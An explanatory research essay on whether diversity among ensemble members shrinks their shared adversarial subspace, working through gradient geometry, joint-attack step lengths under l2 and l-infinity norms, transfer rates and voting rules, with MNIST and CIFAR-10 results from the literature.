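# Why diversity among an ensemble's members shrinks their shared adversarial subspace, and how far this makes the ensemble robust

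## What does it mean for models to share an adversarial subspace?

An ensemble combines the outputs of several machine-learning models, called its members, into one answer. Engineers first built ensembles for accuracy, but since the late 2010s researchers have also proposed them as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly so that a model gets them wrong. A change that fools one member may not fool another, so an attacker has to find one that fools several together. If the members differ enough, there should be few such changes. Researchers call the set of changes that fool several models at once their shared adversarial subspace.

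### Attacking a single classifier

CIFAR-10 is a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as frogs, deer and trucks. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so the input to a CIFAR-10 classifier is a list of 3,072 numbers, or a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. Most experiments on diverse ensembles use CIFAR-10 or MNIST, an older and easier dataset of handwritten digits with 784 grey pixels per image.

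The classifier computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. Suppose the photograph shows a frog, and the frog score is 2 points above the score of the highest-scoring wrong class, deer. This lead is called the margin. The attacker tries to push the margin below zero while keeping the picture plainly recognizable as a frog, so the change must stay within a limit. This limit is the perturbation budget, ε, and it depends on the norm used to measure the size of the change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A typical ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of the 256 brightness levels. Changing all 3,072 values by 0.03 moves the image by 0.03 × √3072, or about 1.7, in ℓ2.

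In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) calls the contest under these norm limits a toy game. He considers it useful for basic research because it is clear and hard to win, but warns that real attackers will not stay within the limits.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave the explanation of why such small changes work that most later work builds on. In a linear classifier, the score is a weighted sum of the input values. If the attacker changes each of n values by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. With ε = 0.03 and n = 3,072, that comes to about 92m. Changes of the same size in random directions mostly cancel, and if the weights are all about equal in size, the shift is typically around 1.7m, or about 55 times smaller.

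Neural networks are not linear, but many behave almost linearly close to a given image, and there the loss gradient plays the role that the weights play in a linear model. The loss measures how wrong the model is, and training reduces it. Its gradient is the direction in which changing the input raises the loss fastest. A one-step attack, such as Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method, moves every input value by ε in the direction given by the sign of the gradient. A multi-step attack, such as projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and brings the image back within the budget whenever it goes outside. With ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack raised one network's error on MNIST to 89.4%, although people could still read the digits easily.

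An attacker who has a model's parameters can compute its gradients and use them to attack it directly, which is a white-box attack. An attacker without the parameters can train a substitute model, create adversarial examples for it, and send them to the target, which is a transfer attack. Transfer attacks work because adversarial examples often carry over from one model to another. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found this when they first described adversarial examples for deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). On MNIST, distortions tuned to a network with two hidden layers of 200 units also caused a 20.3% error rate in a network with layers of 100 units, while random noise of larger average size caused no errors. Distortions tuned to the smaller network caused only a 6.6% error rate in the larger one, so the two networks shared some but not all of their weaknesses.

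### The overlap argument

An ensemble can average its members' scores, take a majority vote, or answer only when its members agree. Some ensembles instead pick one member at random for each input.

Combining networks does little for robustness by itself. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve networks on MNIST that differed only in their random seeds. The ensemble's error rate was 91.1% on adversarial examples built against all twelve networks and 87.9% on examples built against just one. Attacking one network instead of all twelve lowered the error rate by about three points, which makes sense only if the twelve were vulnerable to nearly the same changes to the input.

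In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) tried to stop ensemble members from sharing an adversarial subspace, and they explained the idea with a Venn diagram. A rectangle represents a set of mutually orthogonal perturbations that span the input space. Each member has a circle inside the rectangle, which contains the perturbations that fool it. An attack on a single model can use any perturbation in its circle. With three models, the circles partly overlap, and the attack has to fool more than one member, so it must use a perturbation from the overlap. In the last panel, the circles are farther apart and little overlap remains.

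In this argument, each member's adversarial subspace can stay the same size, so each member can be as easy to fool as before. The ensemble is protected only if the overlap between the subspaces really shrinks. The argument is attractive because making an individual network robust takes a lot of computation and usually lowers its accuracy.

Adversarial subspaces are hard to measure, so Kariyappa and Qureshi compared gradients instead. If two members' loss gradients point the same way, a change to the input that raises one loss will probably raise the other. They measured this agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel gradients, 0 for orthogonal ones and −1 for opposite ones, and penalised it during training. They assumed an attacker who knew the training data and the architecture but not the parameters, so their method was meant to defend against transfer attacks.

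The same idea can be expressed in probabilities. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) considers a majority vote among models that fit the data about equally well but rely on different logic. If their failures on an adversarial input are independent, the chance that the vote fails falls exponentially with the number of members. For example, if an input fools each member with probability 0.3, a vote of five fails about 16% of the time and a vote of fifteen about 5%. Independence is a strong assumption, though. It might hold for an input built without regard to these particular members, but an attacker who can optimise against all of them will look for inputs on which their failures coincide.

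Szegedy and colleagues pictured adversarial examples as lying in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling would rarely hit. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they occupy "broad subspaces", where a direction works if it has a positive dot product with the gradient and the step is long enough. On this view, two models that have learned similar weights are vulnerable over much the same region, which would explain why adversarial examples transfer between them. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues found around 25 adversarial directions shared between two simple MNIST networks, and argued that larger adversarial subspaces are more likely to intersect. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) cite that result and train ensembles to reduce the overlap. *Learning from Peers* (2025) repeats the argument, describing the gradient penalty as a way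 to minimise the overlap of adversarial subspaces.

### Three meanings of "adversarial subspace"

The term covers a count, a span and a region, and authors slide between them.

The count of adversarial directions is the largest number of mutually orthogonal directions in which a step within the attacker's budget ε fools the model. If the model is treated as linear, the count follows from Pythagoras. Suppose the decision boundary, the surface where the model's answer changes, lies at distance d from the image. A step of length ε at some angle to the gradient gets ε × cos(angle) closer to the boundary, so it crosses only if the cosine is at least d/ε. The squared cosines between the gradient and a set of orthogonal directions add up to at most 1, so at most (ε/d)² of those directions can succeed. Tramèr and colleagues prove that this many always exist, rounded down and capped by the dimension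 of the input. An attacker whose budget is four times the distance to the boundary therefore has 16. Doubling the budget quadruples the count for the same model, so a count means little unless ε is also given.

The span is everything the attacker can reach by adding and scaling those directions, and it is a true linear subspace. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured what lies between the axes for 100 CIFAR-10 test images. For each image they found the nearest boundary point, then the nearest one in a direction orthogonal to the first, and so on for dozens of axes. They then sampled 100 random directions inside the resulting space. As axes were added, the distance to the boundary grew smoothly, and more slowly than the number of axes. That supports the broad-region view over the pockets. But they report distances only for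 directions that reached the boundary before the pixel values left their allowed range. These were at least 40% of sampled directions for ordinary networks and 60% for adversarially trained ones (networks trained on attacks against themselves). Many of the rest may have pointed away from the boundary, as half of all directions in such a span would for a linear model.

The region is the full set of perturbations within the budget that fool the model, which is what an attacker cares about. It is not a subspace, because a subspace contains the opposite of every step in it, and the opposite of a step that fools the model may not fool it. In the frog example, the margin is 2, so a change that lowers it by 3 leaves a margin of −1, and the classifier labels the image "deer". In a linear model, the opposite change raises the margin to 5. Reversing any step that fools a two-class linear model more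 than doubles the margin. A subspace also contains the zero step, which the region leaves out because the classifier gets the original image right. For a two-class linear model, the region is a cap, the slice of the budget ball that lies beyond the boundary.

Real networks come fairly close to this. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, drew two-dimensional slices through the input space of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. In their main examples, the region of errors looked like a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. The fit is rough. For one CIFAR-10 image, a flat boundary would put the nearest error at distance 0.081, but their attack found one at 0.159. Some other slices show more complicated shapes, and with ten classes a different wrong answer may lie in the opposite direction, so a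 reversed step can occasionally fool a real network too.

The half-space also explains how adversarial regions can be broad and still look like small pockets. Ford and colleagues calculate that, in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, a linear model that misclassifies 1% of randomly perturbed copies of an image, typically 5.54 away from it, must also make an error only 0.23 away. The error region is enormous and begins very near the image, yet 99 of 100 random steps miss it, even when they are much longer than 0.23.

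The circles in the Venn diagram hold orthogonal directions, so the diagram counts directions. Wang and Liu (2022), in *Adversarial Ensemble Training by Jointly Learning Label Dependencies and Member Models*, redraw it with circles that represent the space spanned by the fooling perturbations. But the attacker needs a point in the intersection of the members' adversarial regions, and these regions can meet even when the diagram shows no overlap. Suppose one member fails along one direction and another fails along an orthogonal direction. Neither direction lies in both circles, but a diagonal step that combines the two may fool both members if the budget allows. Tramèr and colleagues built such a case by modifying MNIST so that a linear and a quadratic model had different weaknesses. Neither model's adversarial examples transferred to the other, and fooling both required combining the two perturbations.

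*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by defining overlap without subspaces. For each permitted input, it lists the models in a pool that the input compromises, and longer lists mean more overlap. It measures a pool's robustness as the smallest number of inputs that together compromise a chosen share of the models, divided by the size of the pool. On MNIST, a pool that varied in architecture, data and training scored clearly higher at ε = 0.05 than a pool that varied only in random initialisation. Part of that gap could reflect more robust individual models, though, because the score is also high when no set of inputs compromises the chosen share.

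### What the argument takes for granted

Turning the diagram into a working defence requires assuming that an attack must fool every member. The sources word this condition differently. Kariyappa and Qureshi write "more than one", and Wang and Liu write "all individual models". How many members an attacker must fool depends on how the ensemble combines their outputs. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) study ensembles that pick a member at random. They count a perturbation as adversarial if it lowers the expected accuracy, so fooling one member is enough.

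The argument also depends on gradients revealing the overlap. A gradient gives the slope of the loss at one point, but the region extends over the whole budget ball, so two models whose gradients differ at the photograph may still share adversarial examples a distance ε away. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) restates the idea and presents the link between aligned gradients and a larger common subspace as a hypothesis.

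It must also be possible to reduce the overlap without losing accuracy. Members that all classify frogs correctly have to agree about a good deal, and it is not obvious how much their mistakes can still differ. The early evidence is mixed. In the MNIST comparison by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, the most varied pool was also the most accurate, at 99.2% against 98.0% for the least varied, but its variety came partly from better architectures. Kariyappa and Qureshi, who used a training penalty to make members with the same architecture differ, report a slight drop in accuracy on unaltered images.

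## How much harder does low overlap make an attack on all members?

If each member behaves linearly within the attacker's budget, a step's effect on that member depends only on the step's length and its angle to the member's gradient. If the attacker must also fool every member, working out how much low overlap helps becomes a geometry problem with exact answers. Real networks curve, and an ensemble that averages or votes can fail while some of its members are still right, so these answers describe simple conditions that mostly favour the ensemble.

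### The cone of shared harmful directions

For a given photograph, let g₁, g₂ and so on be the members' gradients, each pointing in the direction that shrinks that member's margin fastest. A small step shrinks a member's margin if it makes an angle of less than 90° with that member's gradient, so these steps fill a half-space. A step that harms every member must lie in all the half-spaces. Their intersection is a cone, meaning that if it contains one step, it contains every longer or shorter step in the same direction.

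Adam and Speciel (2020) proposed measuring this cone in their paper *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks*. Their diversity condition is met if no step from any unaltered image lowers all the members' confidence in the correct class at once. For ensembles that don't meet it, they define a gradient diversity rating, the share of all directions that lie in the cone, averaged over a set of test images. A single model or several copies of it would score 0.5. An ensemble that meets the condition scores 0, so lower is better.

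For two members, only the part of the step in the plane of their gradients matters. In that plane, each half-space is a half-circle. If the gradients differ by an angle θ, the half-circles overlap in an arc of π − θ out of 2π, so the cone holds (π − θ)/2π of all directions. That fraction is a half for parallel gradients, a third at 60°, a quarter at 90° and zero at 180°.

With M orthogonal gradients, a random direction is equally likely to point with or against each one, and the M outcomes are independent, so the cone contains 1 in 2^M directions. For five or more members at arbitrary angles there is no convenient formula, and Adam and Speciel suggest estimating the cone's share of directions by random sampling.

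The diversity condition is very hard to meet. If no gradient is a linear combination of the others, there is always a step that shrinks every margin by the same amount, because finding it means solving M equations in 3,072 unknowns, one for each input dimension of CIFAR-10. The cone can be empty only if some weighted sum of the gradients is zero, with no negative weights and not all weights zero. This is unlikely to happen by chance. If the gradients pointed in independent random directions, an ensemble would need 6,144 members for an even chance of an empty cone.

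Adam and Speciel warn against reading the rating as a measure of robustness. Three ordinary models with orthogonal gradients score 1/8, while three copies of one adversarially trained model score 1/2, yet the copies may well be harder to fool. They also describe an ensemble with one member per class, each always outputting its own class. No attacker can make all its members wrong, and it gets the best possible rating, 0, but its members never agree on a correct answer.

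They tested the rating on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grey pictures of clothing. On each dataset they trained five three-model ensembles, using a penalty that pushed the gradients apart in three of the ensembles. They made further ensembles by mixing members from the five, then ran three white-box attacks. Ensembles with a lower rating tended to resist more attacks.

The evidence is thin, though. They ran two of the attacks, including PGD, on only 500 images, and at larger budgets PGD succeeded so often that the penalty made no visible difference. They also counted an attack as successful only if all three members gave the same wrong answer. If two members read an altered 4 as a 9 and the third read it as a 7, that counted as a failure even though all three were wrong.

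Adam and Speciel also divided each ensemble's failure rate by the product of its members' failure rates, which gives about 1 if the members fail independently. This ratio fell along with the rating, but it depends heavily on how strong the attack is. For three identical members, the ratio is 0.2/0.2³, or 25, if the attack fools them 20% of the time, but it drops to 1, the same as for independent members, if the attack always fools them.

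### The shortest step that fools every member

The rating leaves out the margins and the budget. A direction counts as harmful if it lowers every member's confidence at all, even if the attacker would have to move along it far beyond the budget before any answer changed. The difficulty of the attack depends on the length of the shortest step that overcomes every margin.

The shortest ℓ2 step to a linear model's boundary is along the gradient, and its length is the margin divided by the gradient's length. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) gives a short proof. For simplicity, suppose every member has a gradient of length 1 and a margin of m. The attacker then needs a step of length m to reach any one member's boundary.

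If two members have orthogonal gradients, the attacker can move m along g₁ and then m along g₂. Neither move undoes the other, and the straight-line distance is √2 × m, so fooling both members takes a step only about 41% longer than fooling one.

The general case assumes that every pair of gradients has the same cosine similarity, c. Let s be the sum of all M gradients. Its squared length is M + M(M − 1)c, with M terms for the gradients themselves and M(M − 1) for the pairs. A step along s shrinks all the margins at the same rate. No other direction does better: a step v that overcomes every margin has a dot product of at least m with each gradient, and so at least Mm with s, which is possible only if v is at least Mm/|s| long. Substituting the length of s gives the attacker's cost:

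smallest ℓ2 step = m × √( M / (1 + (M − 1)c) )

Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues prove this in *Exploiting Joint Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations* for gradients of any common length, with the result divided by that length. Their theorem has a small flaw as stated. It requires only that each member's score change by a given amount in either direction, and when gradients are more than 90° apart, a shorter step can do that by raising some scores and lowering others. The formula is correct if every score has to fall, as in the attack they describe.

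The table's values are calculated from the formula for three members with margins of 1, not measured. For three members, the cone's share of directions is 1/2 minus 1/(4π) times the sum of the three pairwise angles.

| Cosine between gradients | Angle | Share of directions that harm all three | Smallest ℓ2 step that fools all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 26° | 39% | 1.04 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 25% | 1.22 |
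| 0 | 90° | 12.5% | 1.73 |
| −0.25 | 104° | 6.5% | 2.45 |
| −0.45 | 117° | 1.4% | 5.48 |
| −0.5 | 120° | 0 | none exists |

Reducing the cosine between members' gradients from 0.9 to 0.5 increases the perturbation size needed to fool all of them by only 18%. Reducing it from 0.9 to 0, where the gradients are orthogonal, increases that size by 67%. The increase becomes large only when the gradients begin to oppose each other.

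The step length the attack needs also equals m divided by the length of the members' average gradient. Diversity protects the ensemble by making the gradients partly cancel, which shortens their average. Three orthogonal gradients of length 1 have an average of length 0.58, so the attack needs a step of m/0.58, or 1.73m. When the cosine between each pair reaches −0.5, the three gradients cancel completely. The members' average score then has no slope at that photograph, and to first order no step can shrink all three margins.

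### Adding more members

The squared length of s cannot be negative, so c cannot fall below −1/(M − 1). This limit is −1 for two members, −0.5 for three, −0.25 for five and −0.11 for ten. Three members can point away from one another in a plane, but a large ensemble can hardly do better than orthogonal members.

Within that narrow range, the perturbation size needed to fool every member is very sensitive to c. For ten members, the formula gives 2.3m at c = 0.1, 3.2m at c = 0 and 10m at c = −0.1. A large ensemble could in principle gain a lot from slightly negative cosines, but for ten members the gradients would have to cancel almost perfectly at every photograph.

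Positive cosines are more likely for members that have all learned to recognise frogs, and they limit how large a perturbation the attacker needs. As members are added, the required size approaches m/√c but never exceeds it. With c = 0.5, fooling ten members takes a perturbation of size 1.35m, and fooling any number takes at most 1.41m, the same as for two orthogonal members.

The exponential benefit of majority voting similarly depends on independent failures. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* also gives a bound for correlated failures, which levels off as the ensemble grows. If an attack fools each member 30% of the time and any two members' failures have a correlation of 0.1, the bound on the vote's failure rate never drops below about 34%, which is above a single member's 30%. With a correlation of 0.01, it levels off at 5%. These are upper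 bounds, so the true rates may be lower.

Adam and Speciel argue that in a large ensemble, a pairwise cosine penalty like Kariyappa and Qureshi's effectively requires orthogonal gradients. They expect separately trained models to have orthogonal gradients already, so the penalty would add nothing. But Goodfellow and colleagues' twelve separately trained MNIST networks had nearly the same weaknesses, which is hard to reconcile with orthogonal gradients.

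Even full orthogonality gives much less protection than the narrow cone suggests. With ten orthogonal members, 1 direction in 1,024 harms them all, but an attack on all ten needs a perturbation only 3.2 times as large as an attack on one. With a hundred, about one direction in 10^30 harms them all, and the perturbation must be ten times as large.

The two numbers differ so much because an attacker who knows the gradients can add them up and step along the sum instead of sampling directions at random. Random search would work very poorly even if every direction it tried lay in the cone. As with a single model, the many small changes in a random step mostly cancel each other's effects, so the step would have to be tens of times longer than the best one.

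The number of adversarial directions, which is the quantity in Kariyappa and Qureshi's Venn diagram, changes at yet another rate. A single linear model at distance d from its boundary has (ε/d)² of them, and the same argument applied to the average gradient shows that M orthogonal members share only (ε/d)²/M, rounded down. Where one member has 16, three orthogonal members share 5, ten share 1 and seventeen share none. With each orthogonal member added, the share of directions that harm every member halves, while the number of shared adversarial directions falls as 1/M and the smallest perturbation that fools every member grows as the square root of M. A statement that diversity has shrunk the adversarial subspace could refer to any of these, but only the size of that smallest perturbation determines whether the attack is still possible within the limit ε.

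### Unequal members

Members are rarely equally hard to fool. If their gradients are orthogonal, the smallest perturbation that fools all of them has a length equal to the square root of the sum of the squared distances to their boundaries. That length is 1.41 for two members at distance 1, but 1.005 for one member at distance 1 and another at distance 0.1, so the weaker member adds almost nothing even though its gradient is orthogonal to the other's. If the gradients are parallel, the length is the distance to the hardest member's boundary.

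Dabouei and colleagues therefore train members to have gradients of similar length as well as different directions. They tested 1,000 images per dataset with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly steps towards the nearest boundary of a linear approximation of the model. For ensembles of four, the smallest ℓ2 step it found that fooled the ensemble was 2.75 times as long as the one for the most robust member on MNIST, 2.5 times on CIFAR-10 and 2.4 times on the harder CIFAR-100. The gain was much smaller without the training term that evened out gradient lengths.

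These ensembles exceeded the factor of 2 that four orthogonal members would give. If the formula held exactly, the measured factors would correspond to cosines between −0.10 and −0.16, while the limit is −0.33. But Dabouei and colleagues describe their measured cosines as close to the limit, and the formula already gives a factor of 4 at −0.25. The real gain was therefore probably smaller than the linear calculation predicts. DeepFool may also miss shorter steps, and an attack on an averaging ensemble need not fool every member, so the factors are at best a rough check on the theorem.

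### The choice of norm

All of this uses the ℓ2 norm, under which moving in an additional direction makes the step longer. Under the ℓ∞ norm, an attacker who has already changed some pixels by 0.01 can change all the others by 0.01 without making the step any longer.

According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can reduce a single linear model's margin by at most ε times the ℓ1 norm of its gradient, which is the sum of the gradient's absolute values. So the smallest perturbation that fools one linear member has a size equal to its margin divided by that norm.

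For norms in general, Dabouei and colleagues define the attack on several members as finding the smallest step that lowers every member's score by the required amount. They find no general closed-form solution outside ℓ2, though standard optimisation methods can solve the problem numerically. Two cases are easy to work out by hand. In both, two members have orthogonal gradients on a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, and the attacker can fool either member alone by changing the relevant values by 0.01.

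In one pair, the two members depend on different values. One member's gradient is 1 on the first 1,536 values and 0 elsewhere, and the other's is 1 on the remaining 1,536. Both margins are 15.36. The attacker changes each value in the first half of the image by 0.01 to fool one member and each value in the second half by 0.01 to fool the other. The ℓ∞ size of the perturbation is still 0.01, so the second member gives no protection. Under ℓ2, the second member would raise the required perturbation size by 41%.

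In the other pair, both members use every value. One gradient is +1 everywhere, the other is +1 on the first half and −1 on the second half, and both margins are 30.72. On the second half of the image, any change that lowers one member's margin raises the other's by the same amount, so the attacker gains nothing there. Changes to the first half can lower both margins, but with only half the values to work with, the attacker has to change each by 0.02. The required ℓ∞ perturbation doubles, while the required ℓ2 perturbation again rises by 41%.

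So a cosine of 0 can mean no protection, or it can double the perturbation the attacker needs. Adam and Speciel's rating does not distinguish the two pairs either, since both leave a quarter of all directions in the cone. Under ℓ∞, the attack gets harder when members use the same pixels in conflicting ways, because the attacker cannot change those pixels in a way that works against both members.

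Adding dense members also gives uneven gains. If every combination of +1 and −1 across the members occurs equally often, two members double the ℓ∞ perturbation needed to fool them all, a third adds nothing, and ten multiply it by 4.1, compared with 3.2 in ℓ2.

This matters because CIFAR-10 and MNIST experiments commonly use the ℓ∞ norm, while training penalties usually reduce cosine similarity, which fits ℓ2 geometry. Dabouei and colleagues found that spreading the gradients apart led their members to rely on distinct sets of features. To the extent that those features are different pixels, this diversity does not hinder an ℓ∞ attacker.

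### Low transfer and cheap joint attacks

The transfer rate, which is how often an attack on one member also fools another, drops much faster than the difficulty of a joint attack rises. A low transfer rate is therefore weaker evidence of low overlap than it seems.

*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set* gives the exact rule for linear models under ℓ2. If an attacker takes a step of length η in the direction that reduces one model's margin fastest, another model's margin shrinks by η times the length of that other model's weight vector times the cosine between the two weight vectors. The attack therefore transfers better between more similar models. With exponential loss (e to the power of minus the margin) and weight vectors of length 1, a step of length 1 multiplies the other model's loss by 2.5 at a cosine of 0.9 and leaves it unchanged at 0. At −0.25, the step reduces the loss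 by 22%, so attacking one model makes the other more secure.

The theorem covers an attacker who aims at one model. If two members have equal margins m, an attack aimed at only one of them must have length m/c to fool the other too. If the cosine c is 0.5, that length is 2m; if it is 0.1, the length is 10m; and if it is 0, no length is enough. An attack aimed at both members needs a length of only 1.15m at a cosine of 0.5, 1.35m at 0.1 and 1.41m at 0. A joint attack can therefore fool two members even if no attacks transfer between them, as is the case for Tramèr and colleagues' linear and quadratic models.

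Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, trained five linear classifiers to tell apart the MNIST digits 0, 1 and 2, and blanked out a random 75% of the pixels for each, so that the classifiers relied on mostly different pixels. All five were more than 97% accurate. They then attacked 100 images that all five classified correctly, and recorded the highest accuracy among the five. For attacks built against a single classifier, that accuracy stayed at 99% or more even with an ℓ2 budget of 40, which is more than the distance of 28 between an all-black and an all-white image. An attack designed against all five reduced it to 16.8% with a budget of 1.3.

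That attack chose at random among several perturbations, which an attacker may do when the defender might use any one of the classifiers. With a single perturbation per image, chosen to fool as many classifiers as possible, the best classifier was still 30% accurate at the same budget, and lowering its accuracy to about 17% took a budget of 1.57. Perdomo and Singer saw the same pattern in five ImageNet networks with different architectures. At a budget of 0.8, attacks on single networks left at least one network 99% accurate. A single perturbation per image aimed at all five lowered the best network's accuracy to 36%, and a random mixture of perturbations lowered it to 24.2%.

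If some step within the budget fools every member of an ensemble of two-class linear classifiers, an attacker can approximate such a step efficiently. The attacker only needs a point in the intersection of half-spaces, and gradient descent on a weighted sum of the classifiers' losses gets as close to one as desired. Perdomo and Singer prove that finding a step that fools a chosen share of these classifiers is NP-hard in general when their number grows with the input dimension, so no efficient method is known. But the difficulty lies in deciding which classifiers to give up on, which the attacker has to do only when no step within the budget fools them all.

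Decision trees, by contrast, have no gradients for an attack to follow. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set* tests its ideas mainly on small trees, with about 100,000 to 1.5 million near-optimal trees for each of six tabular datasets. The attack targeted the best tree for each dataset and changed each input value by at most 0.1. The other trees were then run on the altered inputs. Trees whose predictions on clean data differed more from the attacked tree's tended to be more accurate on the altered inputs. The rank correlation was positive for all six datasets and above 0.7 for four.

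Part of this is arithmetic, since two trees that disagree on only 5% of the altered inputs can differ by at most five percentage points in their error rates on those inputs. A tree therefore has to disagree with the attacked one to escape the attack, but it can disagree and still be wrong.

The same paper also reports joint attacks on up to ten trees, chosen to be as different as possible. The attacks searched every combination of the trees' decision regions. As they targeted more trees, accuracy under attack rose for the best, the average and the worst tree. The paper concludes that a diverse collection forces the attacker to choose between a strong attack that transfers poorly and a weaker one that works on many trees. This directly supports the overlap argument, but the evidence comes from samples of 100 data points and from models whose joint attack required an exponential search. The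 paper suggests that this computational difficulty adds protection, but attackers do not face the same obstacle with differentiable networks.

Their test on images was less encouraging. They used ten classifiers that share a frozen image network but base their decisions on different intermediate concepts, and attacked each with PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Accuracy on unaltered animal photographs was 97.3%. It fell to 44.0% for the attacked model and to 61.7% for the other nine. The other nine therefore lost about 36 points, two thirds of the attacked model's loss. The authors describe this as poor transfer, since switching to another model recovers almost 18 points.

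When the budget is too small to fool all the members with one step, an attacker may still fool them in groups. This matters when the models serve different users, because the attacker can then target different models with different inputs. Suppose ten models have orthogonal gradients and each is at distance 1 from its boundary. A step of length 2 can fool four of them, since √4 = 2, so three steps cover all ten. With a budget of 1.5, each step can fool only two, so the attacker needs five steps.

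Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use this number to define shared vulnerability. For real networks, they estimate it greedily by searching for an input that fools as many models as possible, setting those models aside, and repeating with the rest. The estimate is an upper bound because a better search might find inputs that fool more models.

In one experiment, researchers took 20 MNIST classifiers from their most varied pool and trained them further on 240,000 digit images labelled by a single teacher network. Attacks on individual models succeeded about as often as before, but far fewer distinct attacks were enough to compromise 85% of the pool, because training on a common teacher had increased the overlap between the models' adversarial subspaces.

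## Does an attack have to fool every member?

The step lengths worked out so far apply to an attacker who must fool every member at once, but few ensembles require this. Kariyappa and Qureshi say only that an attack must fool "multiple" members, which is a weaker requirement than fooling all of them. Even that is too strong for an ensemble that averages scores, because one badly fooled member can shift the average enough to change the ensemble's prediction.

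The table gives the smallest ℓ2 step that fools the ensemble under four rules for combining outputs. The values are calculated, not measured, for three linear two-class members, each with a margin of 1 and a gradient of length 1.

| Rule | What the attacker wants | Orthogonal gradients | Cosine of −0.5 between gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only if all agree | A wrong answer | 1.73 | impossible |
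| Answer only if all agree | A refusal | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Majority vote | A wrong answer | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| Average the scores | A wrong answer | 1.73 | impossible |
| Pick a member at random | A wrong answer 1/3, 2/3 or all of the time | 1.00, 1.41 or 1.73 | 1.00, 2.00 or impossible |

### Unanimity and refusal

Jonas and Evans (2020), in *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, describe an ensemble that outputs a class only if every member chooses it, and otherwise rejects the input. This rule fits the overlap argument because the attacker has to fool all the members into choosing the same wrong class. If one member classifies a frog as a deer and another classifies it as a cat, the ensemble rejects the input. Adam and Speciel counted an attack as successful only if all three members gave the same wrong answer, so they were in effect evaluating an ensemble that uses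 this rule.

An attack can be harder if it must push every member to the same wrong class. Suppose member A puts frog 2 points ahead of deer and 3 ahead of cat, while member B puts it 2 ahead of cat and 3 ahead of deer. Suppose also that the gradients of these leads all have length 1 and that A's are orthogonal to B's. Pushing A to deer and B to cat then takes a step of length √(4 + 4), or 2.83. Pushing both to deer takes √(4 + 9), or 3.61, which is 27% longer.

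Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, train for this kind of disagreement, although their ensemble averages probabilities. For each training image, they scale each member's list of wrong-class probabilities to length 1 and reward the ensemble when these lists are close to orthogonal. Probabilities can't be negative, so two lists are exactly orthogonal only if no wrong class has a probability above zero in both. If one member's second guesses for the frog are deer and horse, another's must then be different classes. All the members can still rank frog first, so in principle the reward doesn't reduce accuracy. Pang, Xu and colleagues hope that an attack will push each member towards its own second guess, and so towards a different error.

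Refusals also happen without an attack. Jonas and Evans trained ten MNIST networks, each to be robust on a different digit. On unaltered test images, the unanimous ensemble gave a wrong answer only 0.1% of the time but refused to answer 9.7% of the time. Averaging the same ten networks gave a wrong answer 1.5% of the time and never refused, so the average was right on more than eight in ten of the images that the unanimous ensemble refused. The refusal rate was 5.0% with two members and 8.1% with five.

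MNIST is an easy task, and an ensemble that requires unanimity could refuse far more unaltered inputs on harder ones. Ten classifiers that are each 90% accurate and make independent errors would refuse about 65% of unaltered inputs. A defender wants independent errors under attack, but here they make the ensemble close to useless. Jonas and Evans suggest relaxing the rule for harder tasks, for example by tolerating a few dissenting members or by treating related classes as the same answer.

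Their definition of robustness counts a refusal as a success for the defender. An attacker who only wants a refusal has a much easier job, because fooling any one member is enough. With orthogonal gradients and equal margins, fooling all ten members of an ensemble takes a step 3.2 times as long as fooling one. If the members are unequal, the attacker can target the weakest, so adding members can make a refusal easier to force but never harder. How much this matters depends on what happens after a refusal. If a person checks every rejected image, the attacker can waste that person's time. If a vehicle has to act on a road sign at once, a refusal may be nearly as bad as an error.

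### Majority votes

If a three-member ensemble decides by majority vote, an attack has to fool only two members. When their gradients are orthogonal, that takes a step of 1.41, the same as fooling both members of a pair. In a large majority-vote ensemble with orthogonal gradients, the attack has to fool just over half the members, which takes a step about 71% as long as the one that fools them all.

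The two rules differ most when the members' gradients oppose each other, which is where diversity looked most powerful. When each pair of gradients has a cosine of −0.5, no small step harms all three members, but a step of length 2 can fool any two of them. The third member's margin grows from 1 to 3, but the two fooled members still decide the majority vote.

The attacker also chooses which members to fool, so one very robust member adds little protection. Suppose three members with orthogonal gradients are at distances 1, 1 and 5 from their boundaries. Fooling all three takes a step of 5.2, but fooling the two weaker ones, which is a majority, takes 1.41.

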